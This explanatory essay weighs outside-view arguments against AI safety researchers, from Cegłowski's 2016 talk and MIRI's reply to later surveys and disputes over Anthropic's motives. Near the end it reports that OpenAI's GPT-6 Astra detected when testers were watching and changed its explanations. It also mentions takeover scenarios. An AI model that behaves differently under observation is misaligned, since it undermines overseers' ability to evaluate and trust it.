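# Outside-view arguments against AI safety researchers, and what they show about the importance of the field

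## The 2016–17 dispute and the terms it needs

An outside-view argument judges a claim by who holds it or what it resembles, without assessing the reasons for it. Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) safety research have often argued this way, looking at the people who warn about AI and concluding that the warnings deserve little attention. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made a series of such arguments in a 45-minute talk at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016, and put the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of AI more capable than people, answered him in January 2017 in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*.

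AI safety research here means research on how to build AI systems that do what their makers intend and that people can still correct or switch off. It addresses the risk that a system more capable than its makers might pursue goals nobody meant to give it and do irreversible damage in the process, up to human extinction. Researchers in the field need not think such systems are close. MIRI argued for starting early because the problem is important and useful technical work can already be done.

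The talk took a while to spread. A MetaFilter thread, *Roko's Basilisk* (2016), linked to it on 22 December, and Boing Boing (2016) recommended it the next day as an account of an "irrational and potentially harmful belief system". MIRI replied three weeks later. A copy of the reply, dated 13 January, names the author as Matthew Gray (2017), but MIRI's February 2017 newsletter credits it to Matthew Graves, a new staff writer.

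Cegłowski's target was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage's 2015 review, describes the book as exploring the future of AI and the risks it may pose to human civilisation. Cegłowski reduced the book's case to six premises: thinking minds exist; they run on ordinary physics; minds far smarter than ours are possible; computers can still get much smaller and faster; a machine mind would work at electronic speed; and it would want to improve itself, whatever else it wanted. If all six hold, he said, the result is runaway improvement that ends in disaster. MIRI thought this was a good summary with minor slips. One was in the last premise, since Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would help with many goals and so would often be worth pursuing.

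By MIRI's count, Cegłowski then raised eleven objections to the argument itself and eleven more about the people who believe it and how believing it affects them. He told a story to explain why he wanted both kinds.

### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski illustrated the inside and outside views with imaginary visitors in funny robes and beads, who believe that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and want help preparing humanity for it. A listener who takes the inside view asks how they learned about the UFO and why it is coming, and weighs the answers. After an hour, the listener might find no hole in the case and believe it more firmly than anything before. On the outside view, the listener would still conclude that this is a cult, because the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in the listener's experience points to a cult. The visitors will have a brilliant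 argument for ignoring that experience, but to weigh that argument is to take the inside view again.

For Cegłowski, the inside view means engaging with arguments on their merits, and the outside view means looking at their form and context.

Cegłowski's point about odd clothes rests on an argument about the listener. He recalled driving home through the Vermont woods at night, listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and pulling over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was an extremely persuadable person. He then cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man read one crackpot history after another and believed each of them, then believed each rebuttal. The histories contradicted one another, so they could not all be true, and Alexander decided that his own sense of conviction was no guide in such matters. He called the resulting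 attitude "epistemic learned helplessness". For somebody in that position, finding an argument irrefutable is almost no evidence that it is true, because they would find it irrefutable either way. They have to rely on other evidence, such as the robes.

Cegłowski did not think this applied to everyone on every subject. He opened the talk with the Los Alamos physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety and were right, which he credited to physicists understanding the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Near the end, he said that our understanding of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. Together, the two passages suggest trusting a chain of reasoning when it rests on tested theory and being much warier when it does not.

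MIRI drew the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of tests. Anybody can easily test a theory about sand castles. Testing an aeroplane may kill the pilot, and nobody can test a theory of human extinction by letting it happen. MIRI inferred that with risks of this kind people have to rely on abstract argument more than usual, and so have to get good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. Much of the later disagreement is about whether people can do that.

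### The older sense: counting comparable cases

"Outside view" had a technical meaning long before the talk. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past when they judge their plans. Their remedy was to set aside the details of the case and look instead at "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". That set of past cases is a reference class. (Who coined the terms is unclear. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist, credited himself and Amos Tversky, whereas Dan Lovallo says in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that he and Kahneman came up with them in about 1993.)

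The standard illustration is an episode from Kahneman's career, which he retold in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. The team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, who specialized in curriculum development and was dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half years.

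Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage. Fox thought about it and was embarrassed to report that about 40 percent had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox said it was slightly below average. Minutes earlier, Fox had written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's, without thinking to connect it with what he already knew about the other teams.

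The team talked it over for a few minutes and carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later, after the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used it.

Kahneman wrote that it was "surely a fluke" that the outcome landed inside Fox's range, and that this was no evidence for the method. The case for the method is more general. A well-chosen reference class gives a baseline, which is the prediction to make about a case when one knows only its category. To guess the height of a woman in New York, for example, one starts from the average for women in the city, and guesses higher on learning that her son plays centre for his school's basketball team. Details of the case still count, but as adjustments to a baseline drawn from the past. Planners have since turned the method into a formal procedure called reference class forecasting, and *From Nobel Prize to project management*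 presents what it describes as the first practical use in project management, on transport projects.

### One phrase, two methods

Unlike Fox, who counted cases, the person listening to the robed visitors at the door noticed some features, felt that they belonged to a type, and decided on that basis alone.

The two methods are related, and one could turn the UFO story into a proper forecast by listing the groups that have announced a date for visitors from the sky and checking how many were right. The robes would help only in deciding which list to consult. But this takes work that judging by appearance skips. Somebody has to decide what belongs on the list, find both the failures and the successes, and show that the new case resembles the old ones in the respects that matter. Curriculum teams are easy to use as a class because they all do much the same job. It is far less clear what class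 a warning about AI belongs in, or how many members that class has.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, complained about the confusion in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, posted in June 2021. He listed, from memory of hundreds of conversations, what people did in the name of the outside view. The list included reference classes, but also extrapolating trends, deferring to large groups of experts, correcting for a suspected bias by an amount that feels right, and what he called the anti-weirdness heuristic, which is to doubt a claim because it sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class, but that figure is an impression and too rough to rely on. The reference entry *Inside vs. outside view* on the EA Forum, a site for people interested in effective altruism, also notes that people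 use the two terms for other contrasts.

Kokotajlo worried that the good record of reference class forecasting lends undeserved credibility to other methods that share the name "outside view". A critic who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" may have a dataset, or may only feel that the subject is strange. Kokotajlo thought this anti-weirdness heuristic had its uses, but he wanted people to say when they were using it and to drop the phrase "outside view" altogether. He seems right that people should ask which method a critic is using, though the phrase is too well established to abandon. "Outside-view argument" is still a convenient name for both, provided that nobody treats a judgment based on how strange something seems as being as reliable as one based on counting past cases.

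### Four terms for weighing the arguments

An ad hominem is an objection to a claim based on the character, motives or circumstances of the person making it. In MIRI's example, "You are a clown" is just as good a retort to a clown who says that 2+2=4 as to one who says that 2+2=5, whereas "What you said implies that 0=1" works only against the clown who is wrong.

A debunking argument holds that a belief has a cause unconnected to its truth, so the fact that people hold it is not evidence for it. Cegłowski made such an argument when he said that ideas about superintelligence appeal to religious instincts, and he counted four ways in which they promise immortality. If people would believe in superintelligence for comfort whether or not it was coming, the number of believers is not evidence that it is coming. This kind of argument can remove a reason for belief, but it does not show that the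 belief is false or undermine separate grounds for it.

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. MIRI granted, for instance, that anyone should start with a low prior on living at a pivotal moment in history, since most moments are not pivotal, but added that enough evidence could overcome it.

The likelihood ratio says how much evidence moves a prior. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

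likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

If an argument convinces careful listeners 60 percent of the time when its conclusion is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who starts at 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9, and a ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 9, which is 25 percent. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If clowns add as well as other people, learning that a clown did a sum has a ratio of 1 for whether the sum is correct. For the listener in the car in Vermont, being persuaded also has a ratio of 1.

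### Four questions in one dispute

Cegłowski and MIRI argued about at least four things at once, and a serious objection on one of them can matter little on another.

The importance of the field, meaning how much is at stake in the problem it studies, depends on how large the risk is. Bostrom's premises bear on that, and so does Cegłowski's reply that complex minds probably have complex motives, which would make a single-minded, destructive AI unlikely.

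Cegłowski's "argument from Slavic pessimism" is about whether anybody can do anything about the problem. People cannot build a secure webcam, he said, so they are unlikely to write flawless ethics into a machine that rewrites itself, with only one chance to get it right. MIRI agreed that this was a good reason not to try to write flawless ethics, and said that researchers were looking for designs that don't need to be perfect, such as systems with limited tasks that people can correct. This is an odd argument for a sceptic to make, because if nobody can make such a machine safe, building one is more dangerous.

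Part of the dispute was about the quality of the field's work. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment. MIRI conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions was "a huge problem" and described how it tried to cope. But a field can do poor work on a serious problem, and a funder then has reason to pay for better work, perhaps by other people.

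The robed visitors raise the question of whom an outsider should believe. Most of Cegłowski's outside arguments, such as those about grandiosity and hero complexes, belong to this question.

The claim under test concerns the first of the four. It holds that facts about AI safety researchers are weak evidence about how large the risk is. MIRI made this claim in response to the charge that believers become manipulative and hungry for power. It wrote that such critiques "shouldn't represent much of an update" on the importance of the research, just as one would not set the nuclear security budget by the physicist Leó Szilárd's temperament. MIRI accepted that people should lower their estimate somewhat when an idea looks crankish, but held that this matters much less once they have heard the arguments.

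In the terms above, "weak" means a likelihood ratio close to 1. The claim would be false if researchers with these temperaments, incentives and habits were much more common around imaginary dangers than around real ones. It is also harder to defend when the person deciding cannot follow the technical arguments, as many funders cannot. That person has to estimate the size of the risk partly by deciding whom to believe, so facts about the researchers become relevant to the estimate.

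## The argument from researchers' temperament and culture

In the text on Idle Words, Cegłowski opened his outside arguments by asking what kind of person a sincere belief in superintelligence turns you into. He assumes that the belief changes people's characters, but someone who thinks humanity's survival depends on their work is under much the same pressure to become self-important whether or not they are right. Without further argument, the researchers' self-importance is therefore almost no evidence about the size of the risk (its likelihood ratio is about 1). A stronger argument would show that people of a certain temperament come to believe in the risk whether or not it exists.

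The table lists the eleven arguments, including the passage on alchemy that MIRI counted as the last of them.

| Argument | Charge | Would the risk be smaller if this were true? |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Believers think trillions of future lives depend on their work | No |
| Megalomania | They want to take over the world before AI does | No, and it could be larger |
| Comic book ethics | They see themselves as lone heroes | No |
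| AI cosplay | They imitate the scheming machine they fear | No, and it could be larger |
| Data hunger | They want to collect as much data as possible | No |
| Religion 2.0 | They have put AI in the place of God | No, but their conviction would count for less |
| Transhuman voodoo | They also believe in nanotechnology, mind uploading and immortality | Only if the risk depends on those beliefs |
| Simulation fever | They come to think that we live in a simulation | Only if the risk depends on that belief |
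| Incentivizing crazy | They admire one another for outlandish ideas | No, but their agreement would count for less |
| String theory for programmers | They cannot test their ideas by experiment | No, but any estimate would be less certain |
| The alchemists | Nobody understands minds well enough yet | It could be smaller or larger |

Only the last two are plainly objections to the theory. The others are mostly about how the belief affects people and the technology industry.

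### Heroes and villains

Cegłowski's complaint about grandiosity began with a passage by Bostrom, who represents the happiness of each future life as a teardrop of joy and says the tears could refill the oceans every second for an extremely long time. Cegłowski thought this was a heavy burden for a young developer, and also a convenient excuse for neglecting present problems. Under communism, he said, the promise of fixing the world was used to explain why everything was broken in the meantime. He saw similar neglect in California, which had both Silicon Valley and the highest poverty rate in the United States.

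Cegłowski also described an industry full of rich men who think they are Batman, none of whom wants to be Robin. Bostrom listed six skills that an AI would need to take over the world, among them strategizing, social manipulation and hacking. Cegłowski thought that AI believers in Silicon Valley were working through the list themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator.

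If all of this is accurate, ambitious and manipulative people are close to a powerful technology, which is a reason to worry more about it. It is also doubtful that the description fits safety researchers. Of the believers Cegłowski criticised by name in this part of the talk (Bostrom, Altman, Elon Musk and the futurist Ray Kurzweil), only Bostrom researched the risk. To illustrate megalomania, Cegłowski quoted a remark by Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab about young men who build AI and hope it will spare them the mess of politics. The charge of data hunger likewise applies to whoever trains the systems, and MIRI could not see what it had to do with safety.

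MIRI responded to the charge of a hero complex by saying that it wanted many more people working on the problem and did not mind who got the credit. It added in January 2017 that, with luck, the work would feel like normal research in ten years. It also doubted that people interested in AI safety differed from other programmers, engineers and mathematicians in how much they manipulated others or sought power. Neither MIRI nor Cegłowski, who held the opposite view, gave figures on this.

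MIRI had a better argument about grandiosity. If Norman Borlaug, the agronomist who bred high-yield wheat, had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a listener relying on the outside view would have dismissed him, because hardly anyone in history could credibly say that. The example is a little selective. Many people with equally large ambitions must have saved nobody, so a claim like Borlaug's deserves a low prior. But the listener should not then lower it further because the speaker sounds grandiose. Anyone who believed the claim would sound that way, so this would count the same fact twice.

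### Likeness to religion

Cegłowski called the belief in superintelligence a religion for people who cannot believe in God and so imagine building one. He described the AI in this religion as all-powerful, all-knowing, and either benevolent or the Devil, and said that its believers feel they must act at once and need money to do so.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had made the comparison earlier and in more detail. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same features in popular science books on robotics and AI. In a book with the same main title, Geraci (2010) examined the hope of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec that people will copy their minds into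 machines and live for ever.

Geraci's 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies* argues that the parallels "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines, though a resemblance between two stories is not by itself evidence about machines. The essay concedes that Moravec and Kurzweil could point to measurable technical progress, which is more promising evidence than a vision in the night. It then argues that exponential growth cannot last, and that software that suggests replies to emails, Kurzweil's project at Google, is a long way from a godlike mind. Much of its case against the prophecy is therefore an inside-view assessment of technology, which somebody has to redo as the technology changes.

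Ruby Thelot gives the most explicit recent version of this argument in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), which lists six stages of a typical millenarian story, in which catastrophe comes before a perfect age: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue, and utopia. In the AI version, the corrupt world is one of frail human bodies, and the trials include mass unemployment. A superintelligence with the wrong goals then threatens everyone, and the saviour is the researcher who works out how to give it the right ones. Thelot concludes that this likeness makes the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy" and more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties.

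But the six stages also fit real dangers. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. An actual asteroid heading for Earth would produce warnings, turmoil, a moment of extreme danger and, if things went well, a rescue by experts. Its fit with the six stages would not be a reason to ignore it. The resemblance counts against a warning only if false warnings fit the stages more often than true ones do, and Thelot does not compare the two.

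Thelot's AI story also combines the views of people who disagree. The idea of escaping the body comes mainly from enthusiasts such as Kurzweil. The idea of extinction comes from people who fear that the enthusiasts will get everyone killed, and Thelot's own summary of their scenario ends with the machine destroying us all and no paradise afterwards. But some people hold both views. Bostrom, for example, wrote about the tears of joy as well as the nerve gas, so the pattern is not wholly artificial.

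The comparison is more damaging as a debunking argument. If people have found stories like this compelling for two thousand years, whether or not they were true, then the fact that another one has persuaded some clever people is weak evidence for it. MIRI accepted that people should be wary of ideas that play to their biases, but said that this could not settle a technological question. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and one has to look at the arguments and the results to learn that only medicine can. That is true, but medicine proved itself largely through results, while MIRI had few predictions it could test and so, like religions, had mainly arguments to offer.

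### Odd beliefs in a bundle

According to Cegłowski, anyone who accepts AI risk has to accept other ideas too, including nanotechnology, immortality, the resurrection of the dead and the colonisation of the galaxy. If AI risk does entail these ideas, his argument is stronger than it looks, because a claim cannot be more probable than anything it entails. For example, someone who thinks dangerous AI entails that mind uploading is possible, and who gives that possibility a 5 percent chance, can give dangerous AI no more than 5 percent.

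But the danger from AI does not imply the other beliefs, since a machine could overpower people even if nobody could upload a mind or profitably settle another star. MIRI made the same point in its reply, saying that beliefs often cluster because similar principles drive them, yet remain distinct. A person can think that AI safety is important and that nanotechnology is unfeasible. The MIRI employee who wrote the reply, for example, found the simulation hypothesis "deeply questionable" on physical grounds. MIRI also observed that an accurate forecast at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have had to include some extreme-sounding predictions, so we should expect extreme implications if AI turns out to matter that much.

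Someone who accepts five strange ideas may have low standards for such ideas. That is a fair reason to give less weight to their belief in a sixth, but their belief does not make the sixth idea less likely to be true than it was before they accepted it.

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, named the bundle TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, is about how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, became a dominant goal of the industry. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to the eugenics tradition. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and repeats the paper's argument that the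 AGI race between companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of it.

This is a theory about why people want to build AGI. If it is correct, it is a reason to object to the companies' values and to care who controls the technology. It gives no reason to think that AGI would be safe, and if a utopian ideology started the race to build it, that seems to make the race more dangerous.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan calls the bundle a loosely connected group of beliefs and questions whether the label is informative. The label is little help in judging the risk, because it covers both companies that want to reach AGI as fast as possible and researchers who want to slow down. For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed researchers in alignment, the part of safety research concerned with giving AI systems the right goals.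 They recruited these researchers almost entirely on the rationalist forum LessWrong, and more than 60 percent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

### Outlandish ideas and missing experiments

Cegłowski thought that AI risk enthusiasts gave one another more credit for more outlandish ideas, because such ideas showed the courage to follow a train of thought "all the way to the last station". If so, extreme conclusions would pile up in the field whether or not they were true, and an outsider could learn little from its members' agreement. MIRI replied that crazier ideas got headlines but did not seem to attract more talent or money, and that researchers engaged more with Bostrom than with Kurzweil because Bostrom reasoned more carefully. This was an insider's impression, and other insiders have been more critical. In free responses to a survey by Berg and colleagues,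 some complained that the field was insular, was too influenced by a few thought leaders, and lacked ways to correct itself.

The comparison with string theory is more about the theory than its followers, although Cegłowski also said of the followers that people who feel confident at the end of a long chain of abstract reasoning should not be running a culture. If nobody can test a theory, the usual way to justify believing it more than its prior is missing, which limits how confident anyone should be in it. That does not make the danger small, since it may also be worse than people think.

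Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) have since made this objection systematically. They searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles on existential risk from AI, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers out of 233 results. They found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share of the papers linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient. Nobody knows how to observe that, and Bostrom's argument, as Cegłowski summarised it, does not require it. Bareis and colleagues concluded that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible.

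The paper is a useful criticism of a weak literature, but its sample leaves out the books and blogs where, as it notes, most of the debate takes place. It also argues from who the proponents are. It groups Altman, Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen with Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord as proponents who come from the longtermist movement, and accuses them of strategic opportunism, though elsewhere it calls Andreessen a "tech accelerationist". The proponents' affiliations and motives have no bearing on whether the 81 papers are any good.

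Cegłowski's comparison with alchemy is the oddest of the eleven, because his own account hardly supports him. He described the alchemists as diligent experimenters who lacked precise instruments and were obsessed with mercury, which is neurotoxic and gave them strange thoughts, much as he believed thinking about superintelligence does. He imagined sending them a modern chemistry textbook, in which they would discover that people had found the Philosopher's Stone. One element can be turned into another, but the gold comes out radioactive, and the same knowledge allows people to make a metal that can destroy a city. So the alchemists were right that matter is made of tiny particles and that their wildest idea was possible, though it was far more dangerous than they knew. Ignorance about minds is a good reason to distrust any detailed story about superintelligence, including a reassuring one.

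MIRI replied that some of the mysteries may not matter. Cegłowski had treated consciousness as the central thing we don't understand, and MIRI thought people might well build a machine that solves problems flexibly without ever learning what makes humans conscious.

### What surveys have measured

Cegłowski and MIRI argued about researchers' characters without any data. Berg and colleagues at the software company AE Studio later gave standard personality questionnaires to about 125 alignment researchers. The researchers scored significantly higher than the general population on neuroticism (a tendency to feel negative emotions such as stress), openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap on neuroticism. Berg and colleagues suggested that this sensitivity may be part of what draws people to AI safety, which is close to what a critic would say.

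Other results fit Cegłowski's picture less well. Fewer than 15 percent of the researchers had a strong taste for risk, and as a group they valued compassion highly. Most did not expect AGI within five years, though they wrongly believed that their colleagues did. Personality scores predicted researchers' views on alignment questions better than chance, but the score that best predicted support for a pause was how much a researcher valued liberty. Berg and colleagues gave a figure for only one correlation, between discounting the future and favouring theoretical research. It was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation.

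The sample is a weak point because respondents chose to take part, and each earned a $40 donation to a safety organisation. One respondent, Kai Williams, wrote that he answered largely to get the money for AI Safety Camp, a training programme with uncertain funding, and that he was not sure he counted as an alignment researcher. The camp received $1,480 of the roughly $3,720 donated, equal to the donations earned by about 37 respondents. Still, when Williams looked through the data, the personality results did not seem to depend on who was included.

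Surveys of effective altruists, a neighbouring community, have produced different results on neuroticism. *EA Survey personality traits in the EA community*, which used data from 2018, found that male effective altruists scored lower on it than the general public. AE Studio's survey of 250 effective altruists found higher levels than the 2018 data, though Cameron B, writing for AE Studio, pointed out that the two samples were six years apart and differed in composition. In the comments on the earlier survey, one of the people behind it described the links between personality and choice of cause as "only small".

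Studies of the wider public are no more consistent. In Japan, *GAAIS-J*, a validation of a questionnaire on attitudes to AI, found a weak positive correlation between neuroticism and negative attitudes (0.14). *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence* found the opposite among 253 Chinese medical students, with a correlation of −0.26. The two studies' results for openness also had opposite signs. Both studies measured attitudes to AI in general. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* found an association between low extraversion and the view that ChatGPT is a danger to humanity, but only among women. The alignment researchers, by contrast, were more extraverted than average.

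The evidence that anxious people are more likely to worry about AI is thin, and it doesn't show whether anxiety causes the worry or the reverse. Reading about extinction might make anyone anxious, but personality scores tend to stay fairly stable through life, which favours the critics' explanation that the anxiety came first.

If the critics are right that the researchers take fright easily, then the researchers resemble an oversensitive smoke alarm. Suppose a good alarm rings for 80 percent of fires and 5 percent of burnt toast, while an oversensitive one rings for 95 percent of fires and 50 percent of burnt toast. Ringing has a likelihood ratio of 16 for the good alarm and 1.9 for the oversensitive one. If the chance of a fire was 10 percent beforehand, ringing raises it to 64 percent with the good alarm but only to about 17 percent with the oversensitive one. Learning that the alarm is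 oversensitive therefore removes most of the evidence, but it would be a mistake to put the chance of fire below 10 percent, because even an oversensitive alarm rings more often when there is a fire.

### The sceptics' temperament

The argument from temperament can also be made against critics of AI risk. Cegłowski said there was something "unpleasant" about AI alarmism, named one of his arguments after Slavic pessimism, and wanted attention for surveillance and other harms that were already happening. A hostile reader could say that he disliked the alarmists and had a rival cause, so he would have found their arguments silly in any case.

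Some research supports the general idea that people can be too calm about danger. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reviews arguments that people judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind, and so neglect new kinds of risk and rare catastrophes. It also cites work on climate change in which people discount the future and reason towards the conclusion they want. These are tendencies of people in general, so we can't tell from them whether a particular sceptic is wrong about AI.

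In a more recent study, Matthew Billet, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues surveyed 1,409 religiously diverse Americans. About a third agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, according to UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse now*. Participants described their beliefs about the end of the world and then, as PsyPost explains, read about one of five kinds of global risk, including technological risk. Those who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action, Columbia Gorge News reported, while those who thought that divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention. Apocalyptic beliefs could therefore lead someone either to exaggerate a danger or to do nothing to prevent it.

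Optimism does not divide the two sides neatly either. Berg and colleagues measured it as a general trait, using statements about seeing the glass as half full, and found a group of extremely optimistic people among the leaders of alignment organisations. These people work on reducing the risk, so optimism alone is not enough to make people dismiss it.

The argument from temperament is weaker against the sceptics than against the researchers in one respect. People join a small field because they already believe in its problem, so whatever temperament favours that belief will be common there. Most people who ignore AI risk have never thought about it, which takes no special temperament. The argument applies better to those who, like Cegłowski, studied the case and rejected it. If temperament explains their verdict as well as it explains the researchers', neither verdict is strong evidence,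 and the listener has to rely on the prior and the arguments.

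## The argument from money, careers and company interest

Financial interests are easier to trace than temperament because salaries, share sales and lobbying leave records, so a critic can say who gains if people believe that AI is dangerous. Critics make three such charges. The first is that safety researchers need the risk to be real to keep their jobs and grants. The second is that AI companies call their products dangerous to advertise how powerful they are. The third is that these companies want safety rules because the rules would burden their rivals. Evidence against one charge may not refute the others. For instance, a researcher at a charity has no product to advertise, and a company could lobby for rules out of self-interest even if its own engineers sincerely fear the danger.

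### Researchers who need the risk

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge about jobs in an essay that his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He wrote that AI safety had become a profession whose members "are paid to be doomers". He borrowed his framework from an old economic account of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, as SiliconANGLE (2023) summarised it, the Baptists are the missionaries of a moral panic and the bootleggers are the people who take advantage of it. He thought anyone who received a salary or a grant for spreading alarm about AI was probably a bootlegger.

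People already in the field do have an incentive to raise alarm. An earthquake institute can stay open through a decade without a major earthquake, but a charity that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe would struggle to stay open if it concluded that none was coming. If money shapes what these people say, we would expect them to be slow to announce good news and to describe the danger as large and unsolved but not hopeless, since few donors pay for hopeless work. Many of them do describe it that way, but they would also do so if that description were accurate.

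Societies pay people to study real dangers as well as imaginary ones, so the fact that somebody earns a living from studying a danger is almost no evidence either way about whether it exists. Cancer is real, even though cancer researchers would lose their jobs if it disappeared. Salaries also can't explain why anyone took up AI safety before it offered any. But they can make the researchers' agreement less informative, because those who come to think the risk is small have a reason to keep quiet or leave, and outsiders then hear only from the rest.

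### Danger as advertising

Andreessen also had an explanation for people who build AI and warn against it. He quoted a remark that the mathematician John von Neumann made about Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this view, the warning is a boast. (The example is an awkward one for him, because the bomb really was as destructive as Oppenheimer feared.)

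Critics revived the charge in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, called on the industry to slow down. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that Anthropic already had a marketing department, named "existential risk". By Trent's account, Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An investor who hears this learns that the technology is extraordinarily capable as well as frightening. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was then preparing for a public share sale and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Bareis and colleagues also think that alarmist claims help the people who make them attract venture capital.

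If warnings are advertisements, we would expect companies to emphasize dangers that make their products look powerful and omit faults that make them look unreliable. Some announcements fit this prediction. According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

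But companies have also disclosed things about their products that few business customers would find attractive. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than that of the previous model. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Astra had begun to detect when testers were watching and changed its explanations accordingly.

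Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. One of them, Gavin Baker, complained in August 2026 that Amodei was feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had contributed to opposition to new data centres. Amodei replied that the public's distrust had other causes, mainly the industry's failure to deliver the benefits it had promised. Kahn (2026) describes the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* and cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year. A company with that much revenue has little need to talk about extinction to persuade people that its products work. The revenue makes it harder to dismiss every claim about the products' power as sales talk, though it doesn't show that they are dangerous.

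### Rules that burden rivals

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, has accused some large technology companies of regulatory capture, which means bending the rules of their industry to their own advantage. He told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that these companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and were stirring up fear of extinction to get laws that would damage it.

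In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

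A week later, Amodei (2025) gave the company's fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a Californian law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had given up significant revenue by restricting what it sold to companies under Chinese control.

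The exemption is a good answer for start-ups but a weaker one for bigger competitors, especially the makers of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American systems. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI and Google, responded with a letter asking the American government not to restrict such models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

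Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban. Quartz (2026) reported that he did want mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. That rule would suit Anthropic commercially, but there is also a safety case for it, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. We can't tell from the proposal alone which consideration came first.

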